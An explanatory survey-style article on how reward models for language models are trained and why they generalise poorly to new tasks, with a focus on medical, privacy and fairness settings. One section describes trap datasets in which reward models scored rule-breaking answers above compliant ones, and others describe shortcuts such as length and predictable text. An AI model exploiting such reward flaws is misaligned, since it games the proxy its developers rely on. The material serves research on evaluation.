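# Making reward models work on new tasks and in privacy- and fairness-sensitive settings

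## What a reward model learns and where it is asked to generalise

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score that serves as a proxy for human preference. Developers use these scores to train a language model to give higher-scoring answers and, after training, to pick the best of several sampled answers. They use a reward model because people are too slow to judge every response. A large project may gather a few hundred thousand human comparisons, while a training run can require scores for far more text than those comparisons cover. Nearly all the text a reward model scores is therefore text that nobody has compared, so the model's usefulness depends on how well it generalises.

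Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, described a general scheme that learns what to achieve from people's feedback, and separately learns how to achieve it. The scheme assumes that a model can learn what users intend accurately enough, and that for many tasks judging a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues deliberately set aside the question of whose preferences should count. That question soon arises in medicine, because patients and physicians do not always prefer the same answer.

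### From comparisons to a score

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two responses, and a label showing which response somebody preferred. A large source of these labels is Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors type their own prompts and vote between the answers of two language models. It had gathered over 240,000 votes by the time Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) described it in *Chatbot Arena*. A language model can also provide the labels, which costs less.

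To turn comparisons into scores, most developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The chance that people prefer response A to response B is then

P(A over B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the scorer to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, which means minimising the average over all pairs of

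loss = −ln σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)).

| Score gap, preferred minus rejected | Predicted chance of the recorded preference | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 95% | 0.05 |
| 1.0 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| −1.0 | 27% | 1.31 |

Each pair changes the scores in proportion to one minus the predicted chance. A pair with a gap of 3.0 barely changes them, while a pair that the scorer ranks in the wrong order changes them a lot.

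The formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so training does not determine how high the scores for one prompt should be relative to those for another. Suppose two answers to a question about headaches score 2.0 and 1.0. Adding 5 to both leaves the gap at 1.0, the prediction at 73% and the loss at 0.31. The scores for every other prompt could likewise be shifted, each prompt by its own constant, without changing the loss. An answer about headaches that scores 7.0 is therefore not necessarily better than an answer about fever that scores 3.0, and blocking all answers below a fixed score relies on a comparison between prompts that the model was not trained to make.

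The usual measure of a reward model's quality is accuracy, the share of unseen pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score, with ties counting as half. Accuracy therefore compares scores only within a prompt.

### What the scores are for

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, in which developers sample N responses to a prompt, score them all and keep the top one. This does not change the language model. Developers can also use the reward model to rank candidate answers and select fine-tuning data. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists this use alongside policy training and inference.

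In policy training, the language model (the policy) writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Left alone, this process can carry the policy far from any text that the human comparisons covered, into regions where the scores mean little. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, the model as it was before preference training. With π for the policy and π₀ for the reference policy, training maximises

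average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The KL divergence is the average, over responses that the policy itself writes, of ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)). It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge, and β sets the weight of this penalty. The policy that maximises this expression gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β). If the reference policy is equally likely to write A or B and A scores one point higher, the best policy writes A 73% of the time with β = 1 and more than 99.99% of the time with β = 0.1. The penalty limits how far the policy can follow the scores but does not correct errors in them.

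### Explicit, implicit and generative reward models

An explicit reward model is a language model with an added scoring head. The network condenses the prompt and response into a list of numbers, its hidden representation. The head multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get the score. Surveys also call this classic design "scalar" or "discriminative".

An implicit reward model computes its scores from a policy's probabilities instead of using a reward head. Rearranging the formula for the best policy to isolate the reward gives r(x, y) = β · ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. Developers can therefore train the policy directly on preference pairs, a method called Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), and compute scores from the trained policy. With β = 0.1, a score gap of 1.0 means that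 training has multiplied the odds of the better answer against the worse one by about 22,000. Spread over 200 tokens (the word fragments in which a language model writes), that is about 5% per token.

Explicit and implicit reward models can generalise differently even when they share the same data, loss and starting network, and neither kind is the safe choice for every new task. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, found the two about equally accurate on data like their training data. On data from other sources, the implicit models lost 3% in accuracy on average and 7% at worst. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained both kinds from six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The implicit models did worse than the explicit ones on paraphrased or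 translated responses, but as well or better on mathematics and code.

Razin and colleagues also tested whether an implicit model judges answers badly when it cannot write a good one itself. They used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit each point once and return to the start. The implicit model distinguished valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, even though it could not produce a valid route itself.

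A generative reward model gives its judgement as text. It may write a critique and a grade, name the better of two answers, or answer yes or no to whether a response is good, with the probability of "yes" used as the score. Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, attributes the growing popularity of generative models to their use of current language models' reasoning ability and their more detailed feedback. A written critique is also easier for a person to check than a number, though some training algorithms cannot use it without further processing. Generative models can also be combined with other kinds of reward model. In the pipeline of the *QuarkMed Medical Foundation Model Technical Report* (2025), a reward model that reasons in writing selects preference pairs, which are then used to train a Bradley–Terry scorer. This approach was chosen because checking medical answers for factual errors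 by hand is expensive.

### What can change between training and use

A team might train a reward model on general chat comparisons, like those from Chatbot Arena, and then want it to score answers to patients' questions. Data from the same source as the training comparisons are in-distribution. The patients' questions and their answers are out-of-distribution, a term that covers several different problems.

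**Prompt shift** is a change in what people ask. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) uses 222 questions of the kind people type into search engines. The questions are short, use lay words and leave out what a doctor would need to know. For example, "How do you treat a baby with a high fever?" does not give the baby's age, and a fever above 38°C is an emergency in a baby under three months. A good answer has to say this or ask the baby's age. A reward model trained on few such questions has had little chance to learn that asking for missing information can be better than giving a complete-looking list of remedies.

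**Response shift** is a change in who or what writes the answers. The chat comparisons contain answers from general-purpose models, but the team may want to score answers from a medically tuned model or drafts by clinicians. Policy training also causes response shift, because the policy's answers drift away from those that people compared. *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (2026) describes another case, in medical models that handle both images and text. To save on expert labels, developers often use a fixed reference answer as the preferred response and the model's own answer as the rejected one. Reference answers tend to be shorter and more structured, so style alone separates the pairs. Style then becomes a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label without making the answer better. In the experiment, the model became more accurate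 at ranking such pairs and its answers shrank to the reference length, but their medical accuracy did not improve. In use, all the candidates come from the model, so they no longer have the difference in style that the ranking relied on.

An early study, *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023), measured the effects of shifts in prompts and responses separately. It tested a reward model for English summaries after machine-translating the source texts (the prompts), the summaries (the responses), or both. Accuracy was 72.3% on the English originals, 70.3% with translated prompts, 65.7% with translated responses and 64.4% with both. The study covered only one small model and a rather artificial kind of shift, but translating the responses reduced accuracy more than translating the prompts. A team that considered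 only how its prompts had changed would miss this larger loss.

**Preference shift** is a change in what people count as better. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had physicians grade a language model's answers to questions from a telemedicine site, then showed some of them to laypeople alongside doctors' answers. The laypeople rated the answers that physicians had marked low in accuracy about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and said they would tend to follow the advice. Warmth can also mislead people. The scoping review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* reports that replies rated more empathetic sometimes agreed less with scientific consensus and had more potential for harm.

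Preference shift needs a different remedy from the other two. Under prompt or response shift, the original voters might well have picked the right answer, but the scorer fails to predict their choice. Under preference shift, even a scorer that predicts those voters perfectly is wrong, so collecting more chat votes will not help.

Even the wording of the task can introduce the shift. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) asked five physicians to rate answers to 30 patient posts for accuracy, completeness and potential harm. They asked ten laypeople to rate the same answers for trust, ease of understanding and whether they could act on the advice. Reward models trained on responses to the two questionnaires would learn different things.

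Labels from clinicians would only partly settle the matter. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a voting site for clinicians, most of them with credentials that the site can verify. It collected 1,571 preferences from 357 people between March and November 2025, well under a hundredth of Chatbot Arena's total. These votes reflect a standard of "better" that is closer to the one the team wants, but a prompt shift remains because the prompts are clinicians' questions, such as how long drug treatment should last after a coronary stent. The votes also don't measure correctness. Among the 153 votes that came with a reason, about a third cited depth and detail and only a fifth cited accuracy, and Wu and colleagues warn that clinicians may favour answers that are wrong but persuasive.

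In practice, these shifts tend to occur together. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models on one dataset of helpfulness comparisons and tested them on others with different prompts, response styles and annotation rules. Models that did well on held-out data from their own source could lose much of that accuracy on another dataset, even though both were nominally about helpfulness. A smaller model supplied the training labels, so the size of the loss may not carry over to human labels. Even with human labels, though, high accuracy on data from the training source does not guarantee high accuracy on other datasets.

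### When the setting is sensitive

A setting is sensitive when its data reveal something about people, as patients' questions do. Someone who asks how to treat pregnancy acne, for example, has probably disclosed a pregnancy. MedArena asks its users to leave out protected health information because the public model interfaces it uses do not meet US health-privacy law, so it cannot test models on cases with full patient records. Formal guarantees such as differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the trained model, address the separate risk that the model will leak private information after training.

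Errors may also affect some groups more than others. Draelos and colleagues point out that language models answer worse when a question contains typing errors, and infer that patients with little formal education may get systematically worse advice. They did not measure this themselves. If a reward model is also less accurate on such questions, best-of-N will pick the wrong answer more often for these patients, who are also the least able to notice the error.

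Mistakes are also harmful, and few people can label them. Depending on the chatbot, physicians in the same study judged between 5% and 13% of answers unsafe. The chatbots date from late 2024, and current ones may do better. But only one physician judged the answers to each question, because there was no capacity for more, and newer models have not removed that constraint.

This suggests an order of work for the team with the patient-question scorer. The team should first diagnose which shift it faces, since the remedies differ, and then test the scorer on comparisons from the new task. Repairing the data, the training or the criteria makes sense only after those two steps. The team should then protect the people behind the data, and finally check fairness on the version that will go into use, because both repair and privacy protection change the pattern of errors. However, if the repair needs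 new comparisons from patients or clinicians, the team has to decide what to protect before it collects them.

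## Why reward models fail on unfamiliar tasks

Preference pairs record which answer people preferred, but not why. Many scoring rules can fit the same pairs, so training cannot identify the rule people actually followed. This problem, called underdetermination, does little harm when the reward model scores text similar to its training data, because the rules mostly agree there. On an unfamiliar task, the rules score answers differently, and accuracy depends on which rule the model happened to learn.

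### Length as an example

Suppose the longer answer wins 70% of the chat comparisons that a team uses for training. A rule that always picks the longer answer is then 70% accurate, both on the training pairs and on unseen pairs from the same website. A rule that picks the answer better suited to the question might also be 70% accurate, since voters are inconsistent, so accuracy on chat pairs cannot distinguish the two rules. Suppose the team then applies them to patients' questions, where a short request for missing details is sometimes the better reply and the longer answer wins only 40% of pairs. The length rule is now 40% accurate, which is worse than chance, while the other rule may still be close to 70%.

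The Bradley–Terry loss shows the same reversal. On the chat pairs, a scorer that uses only length minimizes its average loss by giving the longer answer a lead of 0.85, which corresponds to a 70% predicted chance of winning. Its loss is then 0.61, compared with 0.69 for a scorer that rates all answers equally, so training pushes the scorer towards using length. On the patients' questions, the same lead gives an average loss of 0.87, which is worse than rating all answers equally.

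Real reward models usually combine many features rather than following a single rule, but Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) showed in *Helping or Herding?* that equally accurate models can still differ widely. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same comparisons, producing 25 reward models per task and size. These models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out pairs from the training source. For example, the medium-sized models trained on assistant dialogues averaged 68.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points.

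The models disagreed much more once they had to choose among new answers. Given the same 16 candidates, two models with different pretraining seeds picked different winners more than half the time. Some of those disagreements may have been between answers of similar quality, but that is a weaker explanation for a second result. When one model picked the best of several answers, models with a different pretraining seed scored its choice much lower than it did, while models that shared its seed came closer to its own high score. Part of the scoring rule therefore comes from pretraining rather than the preference data. Disagreement grew further during policy training.

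Agreement between reward models doesn't prove that they are accurate either. Eisenstein and colleagues also found long, unresponsive replies that all the models they checked scored as good. If a shortcut works well throughout the training data, every model trained on that data is likely to learn it.

### What reward models memorise

Which shortcuts a reward model picks up depends on the data. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for them by asking which preference pairs a model gets right only after training on them. They trained the same reward model on 25 different subsets of a dataset. Each pair appeared in 20 subsets and was absent from the other five. For every pair they computed its counterfactual memorisation:

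memorisation = average P(recorded preference), pair in training − average P(recorded preference), pair held out.

P is the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives to the answer people chose. A pair's memorisation is the average P for models that trained on it minus the average for models that did not, so averages of 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.6. A pair with averages of 0.95 and 0.90 has the same memorisation as one with 0.15 and 0.10, although the models rank only the first correctly. Verhoeven and colleagues therefore also analysed the two averages separately. They held out all of a person's pairs together so that a model could not learn that person's taste from their other votes.

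They used two datasets, PRISM and Community. In PRISM, 1,396 people from 38 countries rated answers from 1 to 100, and 21 different language models supplied the answers to each conversation's opening prompt. This gave about 58,000 pairs. In Community, some 770 English-speaking users in India and the United States chose the best of four answers written by the same language model, which gave about 137,000 pairs.

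To find out what made a pair easy or hard, Verhoeven and colleagues described each response with 84 features, such as length, politeness, emotion and whether it complied with the request, and added the datasets' information about users and models. They then used a small neural network to predict each pair's results from the differences between its two responses, and a standard attribution method (SHAP) to estimate how much each feature contributed to each prediction. The network accounted for more than half of the variation in the reward models' performance on pairs they had trained on, but only a third to two fifths of the variation in memorisation.

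**Much of the memorisation was of easy pairs.** In both datasets, training raised the predicted probability most on the pairs that people had separated most clearly. Performance on held-out pairs depended much less on how clear the human preference was. Verhoeven and colleagues attribute this to the loss, which a model can safely reduce by widening the score gap on a pair it already ranks correctly. Ideally, a reward model would instead learn general rules for obvious cases and memorise the difficult exceptions.

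Two features of the experiment weaken that explanation. First, the loss on PRISM included an extra term based on the gap between the user's two ratings, a method taken from Meta's Llama 2. Llama 2's developers reported that this term helps with clearly separated pairs and hurts with similar ones, so it may account for some of the pattern. Second, the margin for Community had to come from cases where several people saw the same prompt. A narrow margin there means that people disagreed about the same answers, and no single score can fit opposite labels, however much the model memorises.

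**The reward models also learned patterns that came from how the datasets were assembled.** On PRISM, the strongest influence on memorisation was which language model had written each answer. The reward models were not given the language models' names, but they could recognise their styles. They ranked the 21 language models much as users did (rank correlation 0.81 to 0.85). When an answer from a generally unpopular language model won, the reward models tended to get the pair wrong unless they had trained on it. Recognising the language model is no help in best-of-N sampling, where all the candidates come from the same one.

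All the answers in Community had the same writer, and the users' own characteristics mattered more there. The reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from people with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these users' English or choice of topics. But nearly all these users had joined in a second recruitment wave aimed at people with less education, so Verhoeven and colleagues attribute the effect to recruitment. Education and recruitment wave overlap so closely that the data can't really separate them. This matters for fairness, because only a real difference in preferences would persist in another sample.

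**Length and compliance carried too much weight on unseen pairs.** The models readily ranked new pairs in which the longer or more complex answer had won, but usually had to memorise those in which the shorter answer had won. On PRISM, the most heavily memorised pairs included some with one-word winning answers. The models also generalised well to pairs in which the compliant answer had won, but had to memorise those in which a refusal had won. Disclaimers followed a similar pattern in PRISM. This default could be harmful in medicine, where the right response may be to decline to suggest a dose or to add a warning.

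These results come from small models, built from a network with 1 billion parameters. Verhoeven and colleagues used low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights, here about 2% of the total. Earlier work suggests that LoRA memorises less than full fine-tuning, so a fully fine-tuned model may well store more of its data. They repeated a reduced version of the experiment on PRISM with a network of 3 billion parameters, holding each pair out only twice. The results correlated strongly with those of the smaller model, and the same groups of features mattered most. On the other hand, they trained for three passes over the data even though accuracy had peaked after one, which probably increased memorisation beyond what a careful developer would get. The feature analysis shows only associations, so it does not establish that changing an answer's length, for example, would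 change the score by the predicted amount.

### Large changes of subject, and smaller traps

In earlier experiments, *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) covered a much wider range of tasks. It used 69 distribution shifts, each pairing a training dataset with a different test dataset. Some shifts were extreme changes of subject, language or difficulty. Others kept the task fairly similar but tested whether the model relied on a particular shortcut.

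Transfer across the extreme shifts was often good. After training only on Python programming problems, a reward model based on LLaMA-30B, a language model with about 30 billion parameters, judged answers about US history with 84% accuracy. Training on easy visual-pattern puzzles gave 75% accuracy on much harder ones. A team that tested only these shifts could have concluded that the model had learned to recognise whether an answer follows its instruction.

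Reward models failed on datasets designed to trap them. In one dataset, the prompt forbade something but mentioned a reward for doing it anyway. A simplified example asks for an animal that barks and forbids answering in capital letters, even though doing so would earn $100. The models often scored the answer that broke the rule above the one that followed it. They also scored common human misconceptions above correct answers.

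Clymer and colleagues noticed that in many of these errors, the reward model favoured text with low perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns high probability. They compared the trained reward model with a rule that always chooses the answer with the lower perplexity and needs no preference training. The reward model's choices matched this rule on 70% of test pairs, but matched the correct label on only 66%. Favouring low-perplexity text may also explain some of the good transfer, because the correct answers to history questions tend to have low perplexity.

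It is less clear why the reward models favoured predictable text. They don't seem to have learned it as a shortcut from the preference pairs, because how well the rule worked on a model's training data had a correlation of only 0.2 with how often the model copied the rule's mistakes. Clymer and colleagues suggest that features common in pretraining text, such as an agreeable tone, are easier to pick up during fine-tuning, though they call their evidence weak. Their suggestion fits the later finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that pretraining seeds influence which answers a reward model favours.

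For the GENIES benchmark, Clymer and colleagues selected 15 varied shifts between training and target tasks, all of which ordinary fine-tuning handled poorly. Even the best of seven training methods was near chance or worse on six of them. The models failed mainly because the training pairs had led them to a different rule. They could learn the target tasks, since low-rank fine-tuning on examples from those tasks reached 94% accuracy on average. The accuracy figures are now mostly of historical interest because GENIES used first-generation LLaMA models and ChatGPT wrote much of the test data. Its contrast between broad changes of subject and tests aimed at specific mistakes is still a useful warning for anyone designing a transfer test.

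### Why implicit models transferred worse in 2024

How a reward model computes its score also affects which rule it learns. In a 2024 comparison by Lin and colleagues, implicit models did only slightly worse on average than explicit ones, but the explicit model was ahead in more than 90% of comparisons on data from other sources, compared with 52% on data from the training source. They then used each kind of model to label new answers for two further rounds of policy training. The policy also did worse with implicit labels, winning 11.1% of the time against GPT-4's answers, compared with 13.9% with explicit labels.

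Razin and colleagues proposed that implicit models do worse because they depend more on the exact words of an answer. The Hamiltonian-cycle experiment is evidence against another explanation, that these models do worse because they must also learn to write good answers.

Consider a single training step on one preference pair and its effect on the score of some new response. For an explicit model whose hidden representations stay fixed, the change in that score is proportional to

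h(new) · (h(preferred) − h(rejected)).

Here h is the hidden representation of a prompt and response, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The exact words affect the score only through h. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so raising the score of one good answer also raises the scores of its paraphrases.

An implicit reward model can raise an answer's score only by making its tokens more probable relative to the reference policy. Because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, making "yes" more likely at some point in a reply takes probability away from alternatives such as "certainly". Razin and colleagues show that the change in a new response's score is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the new response and one from the training response. Pairs of matching tokens have a positive weight, but pairs of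 different tokens that would fit the same context often have a negative one, so training on a good answer can lower the score of a paraphrase.

Razin and colleagues tested this with prompts asking whether the model agreed with a statement. The preferred answers were four fixed replies expressing agreement, and the rejected answers were four expressing disagreement. Explicit and implicit reward models both ranked these replies perfectly, even for new prompts. When the replies were paraphrased, the explicit models stayed at 100% accuracy, while the implicit models fell to about 2%. This is an extreme case, with only eight training replies, and the drop was far smaller on realistic data. But a score of 2% means that the ranking had reversed, as the analysis predicts, rather than become random.

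The same account explains why implicit models did no worse than explicit ones when Razin and colleagues moved them from chat to mathematics or code. That move changes the subject as well as the wording, so similar meanings no longer give the explicit model much of an advantage. Lin and colleagues tested mostly on other collections of chat and summaries, where the shift was probably closer to a change of wording. For the patient-question scorer, the risk is greatest when a reply gives familiar advice in unfamiliar plain language. The derivation also leaves out the changes that fine-tuning usually makes to the hidden representations, which can damage an explicit model's ability to generalise.

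### Helpfulness votes do not cover privacy, bias or truthfulness

Preference shift is a separate risk from prompt and response shift, because votes for helpfulness need not reflect privacy, bias or truthfulness. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) tested this by training four language models of 1.4 to 7 billion parameters on about 100,000 general comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness. Li and colleagues first used supervised fine-tuning to teach each model to imitate the preferred answers. From that point, they trained one version with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, on a reward model's scores and another with DPO.

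| Quality | What the test counted | Average change | When most of it occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine ethics | Wrong acts that the model recognised as wrong | 31% better | Both stages |
| Toxicity | Worst of five continuations of a provocative sentence | No clear change | Slight rise, then fall |
| Stereotypical bias | Agreement with 1,152 stereotyped statements | 150% worse | Supervised fine-tuning |
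| Truthfulness | Correct choices on 817 questions | 25% worse | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Privacy | Disclosure of details the user had said were private | 12% worse | PPO or DPO |

These percentages are relative to the original models. For instance, the share of wrong acts that the models failed to recognise fell from 56.8% to 38.3% with PPO and to 40.3% with DPO.

The damage to truthfulness and most of the rise in bias came from imitating the preferred answers during supervised fine-tuning, which uses no reward scores. The increase in privacy leaks came mainly from the preference stage. In the privacy test, a user stated someone's phone number or another personal detail, said that it was private, and then asked for it. Li and colleagues suggest that a model trained on comparisons of helpfulness learns to comply with the latest request but doesn't learn when to protect information.

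A general tendency to say yes could explain other results in the table besides the privacy result. The bias test asked whether the model agreed with a stereotype, and every "yes" counted as biased. Li and colleagues attribute the increase in bias partly to sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. But the ethics test asked whether an act was morally wrong, and all 983 acts were wrong, so every "yes" counted as correct. A model that said yes more often would therefore look both more biased and more ethical. The ethics test would need to include morally acceptable acts to rule this out.

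Later studies that used different training or tests support some of this experiment's findings. *Aligning to What?* (2025) examined subtle biases, including whether they stem from the scarcity of African American English in training text. It found that preference training did not adequately reduce these biases, and that supervised fine-tuning beforehand seemed to make them harder to change. This fits the earlier results, in which the supervised stage was also important, although finding that training fails to reduce bias is weaker than finding that it greatly increases bias.

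*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) studied a different kind of training, which turns chat models into models that reason step by step, and compared each reasoning model with the chat model it came from. After supervised training on reasoning examples, average toxicity under neutral instructions rose from 17.7% to 41.9%. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks raised it less, to 31.4%, but produced the largest increase in stereotyping. Supervised training raised leaks of personal data from about 22% to 83% when the prompt included examples of refusing to disclose it, but lowered them from 97% to 88% when the examples encouraged disclosure. Accuracy on the ethics test dropped from 59% to 26%, largely because the models refused to answer, whereas ethics had improved in the earlier study. These side effects can therefore go in either direction. In both studies,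 qualities outside the training objective changed substantially, and a test of the objective alone would have missed the change.

There is also some evidence that the content of the preference data causes these failures. *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (2026) kept the helpfulness and harmlessness pairs fixed and added varying amounts of privacy-related pairs before DPO training. In both model settings, models trained on every mixture with privacy pairs were less likely to complete planted test strings than models trained without those pairs. This test measures memorisation of training text, not disclosure during a conversation, so it addresses only part of the privacy problem. Still, the result suggests that teams can add missing comparisons if they know which quality the data lacks.

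### Memorisation, scale and more data

Memorisation can be useful. Vitaly Feldman, whose definition of it Verhoeven and colleagues adapted, argued in 2020 that some learning requires it. Many real datasets contain a lot of rare cases, each with only one or two examples. If only two training pairs show that a reply asking a baby's age can be better than one listing fever remedies, a model may have no general pattern to learn. Remembering those two pairs could still help it with the next question about a feverish baby.

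Verhoeven and colleagues accept that memorisation can help in this way, but object to what their models memorised. In their training runs, going from one pass over the data to three reduced accuracy on unseen pairs from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community, so the additional memorisation did not help there. These figures do not show how much of the accuracy after the first pass already depended on remembered cases.

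Making reward models larger reduces some failures more than others. In the GENIES experiments, with models of 3 to 30 billion parameters, larger models were more accurate on the extreme shifts but not, on average, on the trap datasets. Their mistakes also overlapped more with those of the low-perplexity rule. Eisenstein and colleagues found that moving from 220 million to 3 billion parameters raised accuracy from 65.8% to 71.4% on summary comparisons from the training source, but models from different pretraining seeds still disagreed about which new answers were best. Current reward models often start from much more capable networks, so these experiments cannot show whether the problem persists at today's scale.

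More data helps if it contains cases in which the competing rules disagree. Suppose a refusal is the better response in 10 of 10,000 chat pairs. Collecting 100,000 pairs from the same source would give about 100 such cases, and a model could begin to learn when refusing is right. But if nobody on the website asks about infant fever, collecting ten times as many pairs still yields no examples of it. A smaller number of comparisons chosen to separate the rules can help more than a large random sample, and many repairs to preference data are based on this idea.

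Neither remedy changes what the voters were asked to judge. Li and colleagues did not test models above 7 billion parameters. They expect their results to hold for those models because earlier work found that larger models are not inherently more trustworthy on the qualities that got worse.

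## Testing a reward model before using it on a new task

Developers usually test a reward model on preference pairs held out at random from the training data. Any shortcut the model learned works as well on these pairs as it did in training, so a useful test needs pairs on which the shortcut fails.

The team with the patient-question scorer can get such pairs by holding out whole datasets and changing the prompts and responses separately. It also needs a small sample from the target task, labeled by clinicians. It should use that sample to check the scorer's accuracy, its calibration (whether its confidence matches how often it is right), and the quality of the answer it picks from several.

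### Holding out whole datasets

Le and colleagues built their test from six public datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They trained on one dataset, then measured accuracy on its own test pairs and on those of the other two datasets in its category. The test was zero-shot, meaning that no pair from the other datasets could influence the training, the labels or the settings. A team can easily break this rule by accident. If it tries ten training settings and keeps the one that scores best on patients' questions, it has fitted its model to those questions and needs a second, untouched sample to measure accuracy.

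Datasets meant to measure the same quality can differ a lot. In HelpSteer3 the average prompt has 565 tokens and the average preferred answer 389, compared with 162 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. The preferred answer is the longer one in 59% of Anthropic Helpful's pairs but in only 34% of the pairs in RAIL, a harmlessness dataset. A team can count such features in minutes and can learn before any training that a shortcut, such as preferring longer answers, will fail on the target.

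A team with only one source of comparisons can still keep all of a voter's pairs, or all pairs on one topic, on the same side of the split. This is a weaker test, because the website and its instructions stay the same.

### Changing prompts and responses separately

The six datasets differ in prompts, answers, labellers and labelling rules all at once, so Le and colleagues could not tell which difference caused a drop in accuracy. The team can find out by crossing the two changes it expects:

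| | Answers from general models | Answers from the medical model |
|---|---|---|
| Chat prompts | No shift | Response shift |
| Patients' questions | Prompt shift | Both |

The same kind of labeller has to judge all four groups, or preference shift will also affect the results. The team can measure preference shift separately by asking clinicians and ordinary users to label the same pairs.

It is risky to guess whether new prompts or new responses will reduce a reward model's accuracy more. In a 2023 translation experiment by LeVine and colleagues, changing the responses reduced accuracy more than changing the prompts. *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) found roughly the opposite for agents, which are language models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. The researchers trained a small network to predict whether an agent's attempt at a task would succeed. For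 each new task, they gave the network four successful and four failed attempts, and it judged further attempts by their similarity to these. The network has to score unfamiliar work, like a reward model on a new task, though it is not a preference reward model.

Gill and colleagues measured success with AUROC, the chance that the predictor ranks a random successful attempt above a random failed one, so guessing gives 0.50. The attempts came from three agents (DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-Next-80B and GPT-5-mini) on three benchmarks. When the predictor met an agent that was missing from its training data, its average AUROC was 0.80 after training on one other agent and 0.84 after training on two, compared with about 0.86 for familiar agents. New benchmarks were much harder:

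| Tested on | Trained on this benchmark | Trained on one or both of the others | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 0.92 | 0.76–0.82 | 0.83 |
| Function calling | 0.88 | 0.75–0.78 | 0.81 |
| Clinical diagnosis | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.68 |

The untrained network had the same design but random weights, and was given the same eight labelled attempts. It beat the trained predictor in all nine tests on an unseen benchmark. Its inputs came from a general text encoder that Gill and colleagues left unchanged, so training on the wrong domain seems to have discarded useful information that the random network preserved. A predictor trained on all three benchmarks did nearly as well on each as a predictor trained on that benchmark alone. The network has only two layers, so a large reward model may well lose less. The comparison with an untrained model is easy to repeat, and it can show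 that a respectable-looking score is lower than an untrained network's. On customer service, the trained predictor had an AUROC of 0.76 and the untrained network had 0.83.

For preference pairs, the equivalent baselines are the same language model before preference training and a rule that always picks the longer answer. A reward model that does not beat both on the new task has learned nothing useful for that task.

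### Gain at home, gain on the target and net transfer

Le and colleagues studied weak-to-strong training, in which a small model (the teacher) learns from the original labels and then labels new pairs for a larger model (the student). This imitates a future in which people supervise systems more capable than themselves. The teachers had 1 or 1.7 billion parameters and the students 8 billion, from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families of 2024 and 2025. Three scores compare the student with its teacher:

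- gain at home = student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy, on the training source
- gain on the target = student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy, on another dataset
- net transfer = gain on the target − any accuracy lost at home

The last term is zero when the student matches or beats its teacher at home. The scores also work outside weak-to-strong training if the team replaces the teacher with whatever scorer it uses now. With invented numbers, two candidates might compare with the current scorer as follows:

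| Invented example | Accuracy at home | Accuracy on target | Gain at home | Gain on target | Net transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current scorer | 70% | 60% | – | – | – |
| Candidate A | 76% | 57% | +6 | −3 | −3 |
| Candidate B | 64% | 65% | −6 | +5 | −1 |

Candidate A would score best on an ordinary test with held-out rows, but it is the worst of the three on the target task. Candidate B improves by five points on the target task but loses six on the original task, so its net transfer is slightly negative.

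Both patterns appeared in the real results. In SEAM, the strong model writes reasons based on general principles, and the weak model then chooses the label. With the Qwen models, training on the harmlessness dataset PKU-SafeRLHF raised accuracy on that dataset by 3.4 points but lowered it by 8.5 on Anthropic Harmless. With the Llama models, training on HelpSteer3 lowered accuracy on HelpSteer3 by 15.7 points but raised it by 10.0 on Anthropic Helpful, for a net transfer of −5.7.

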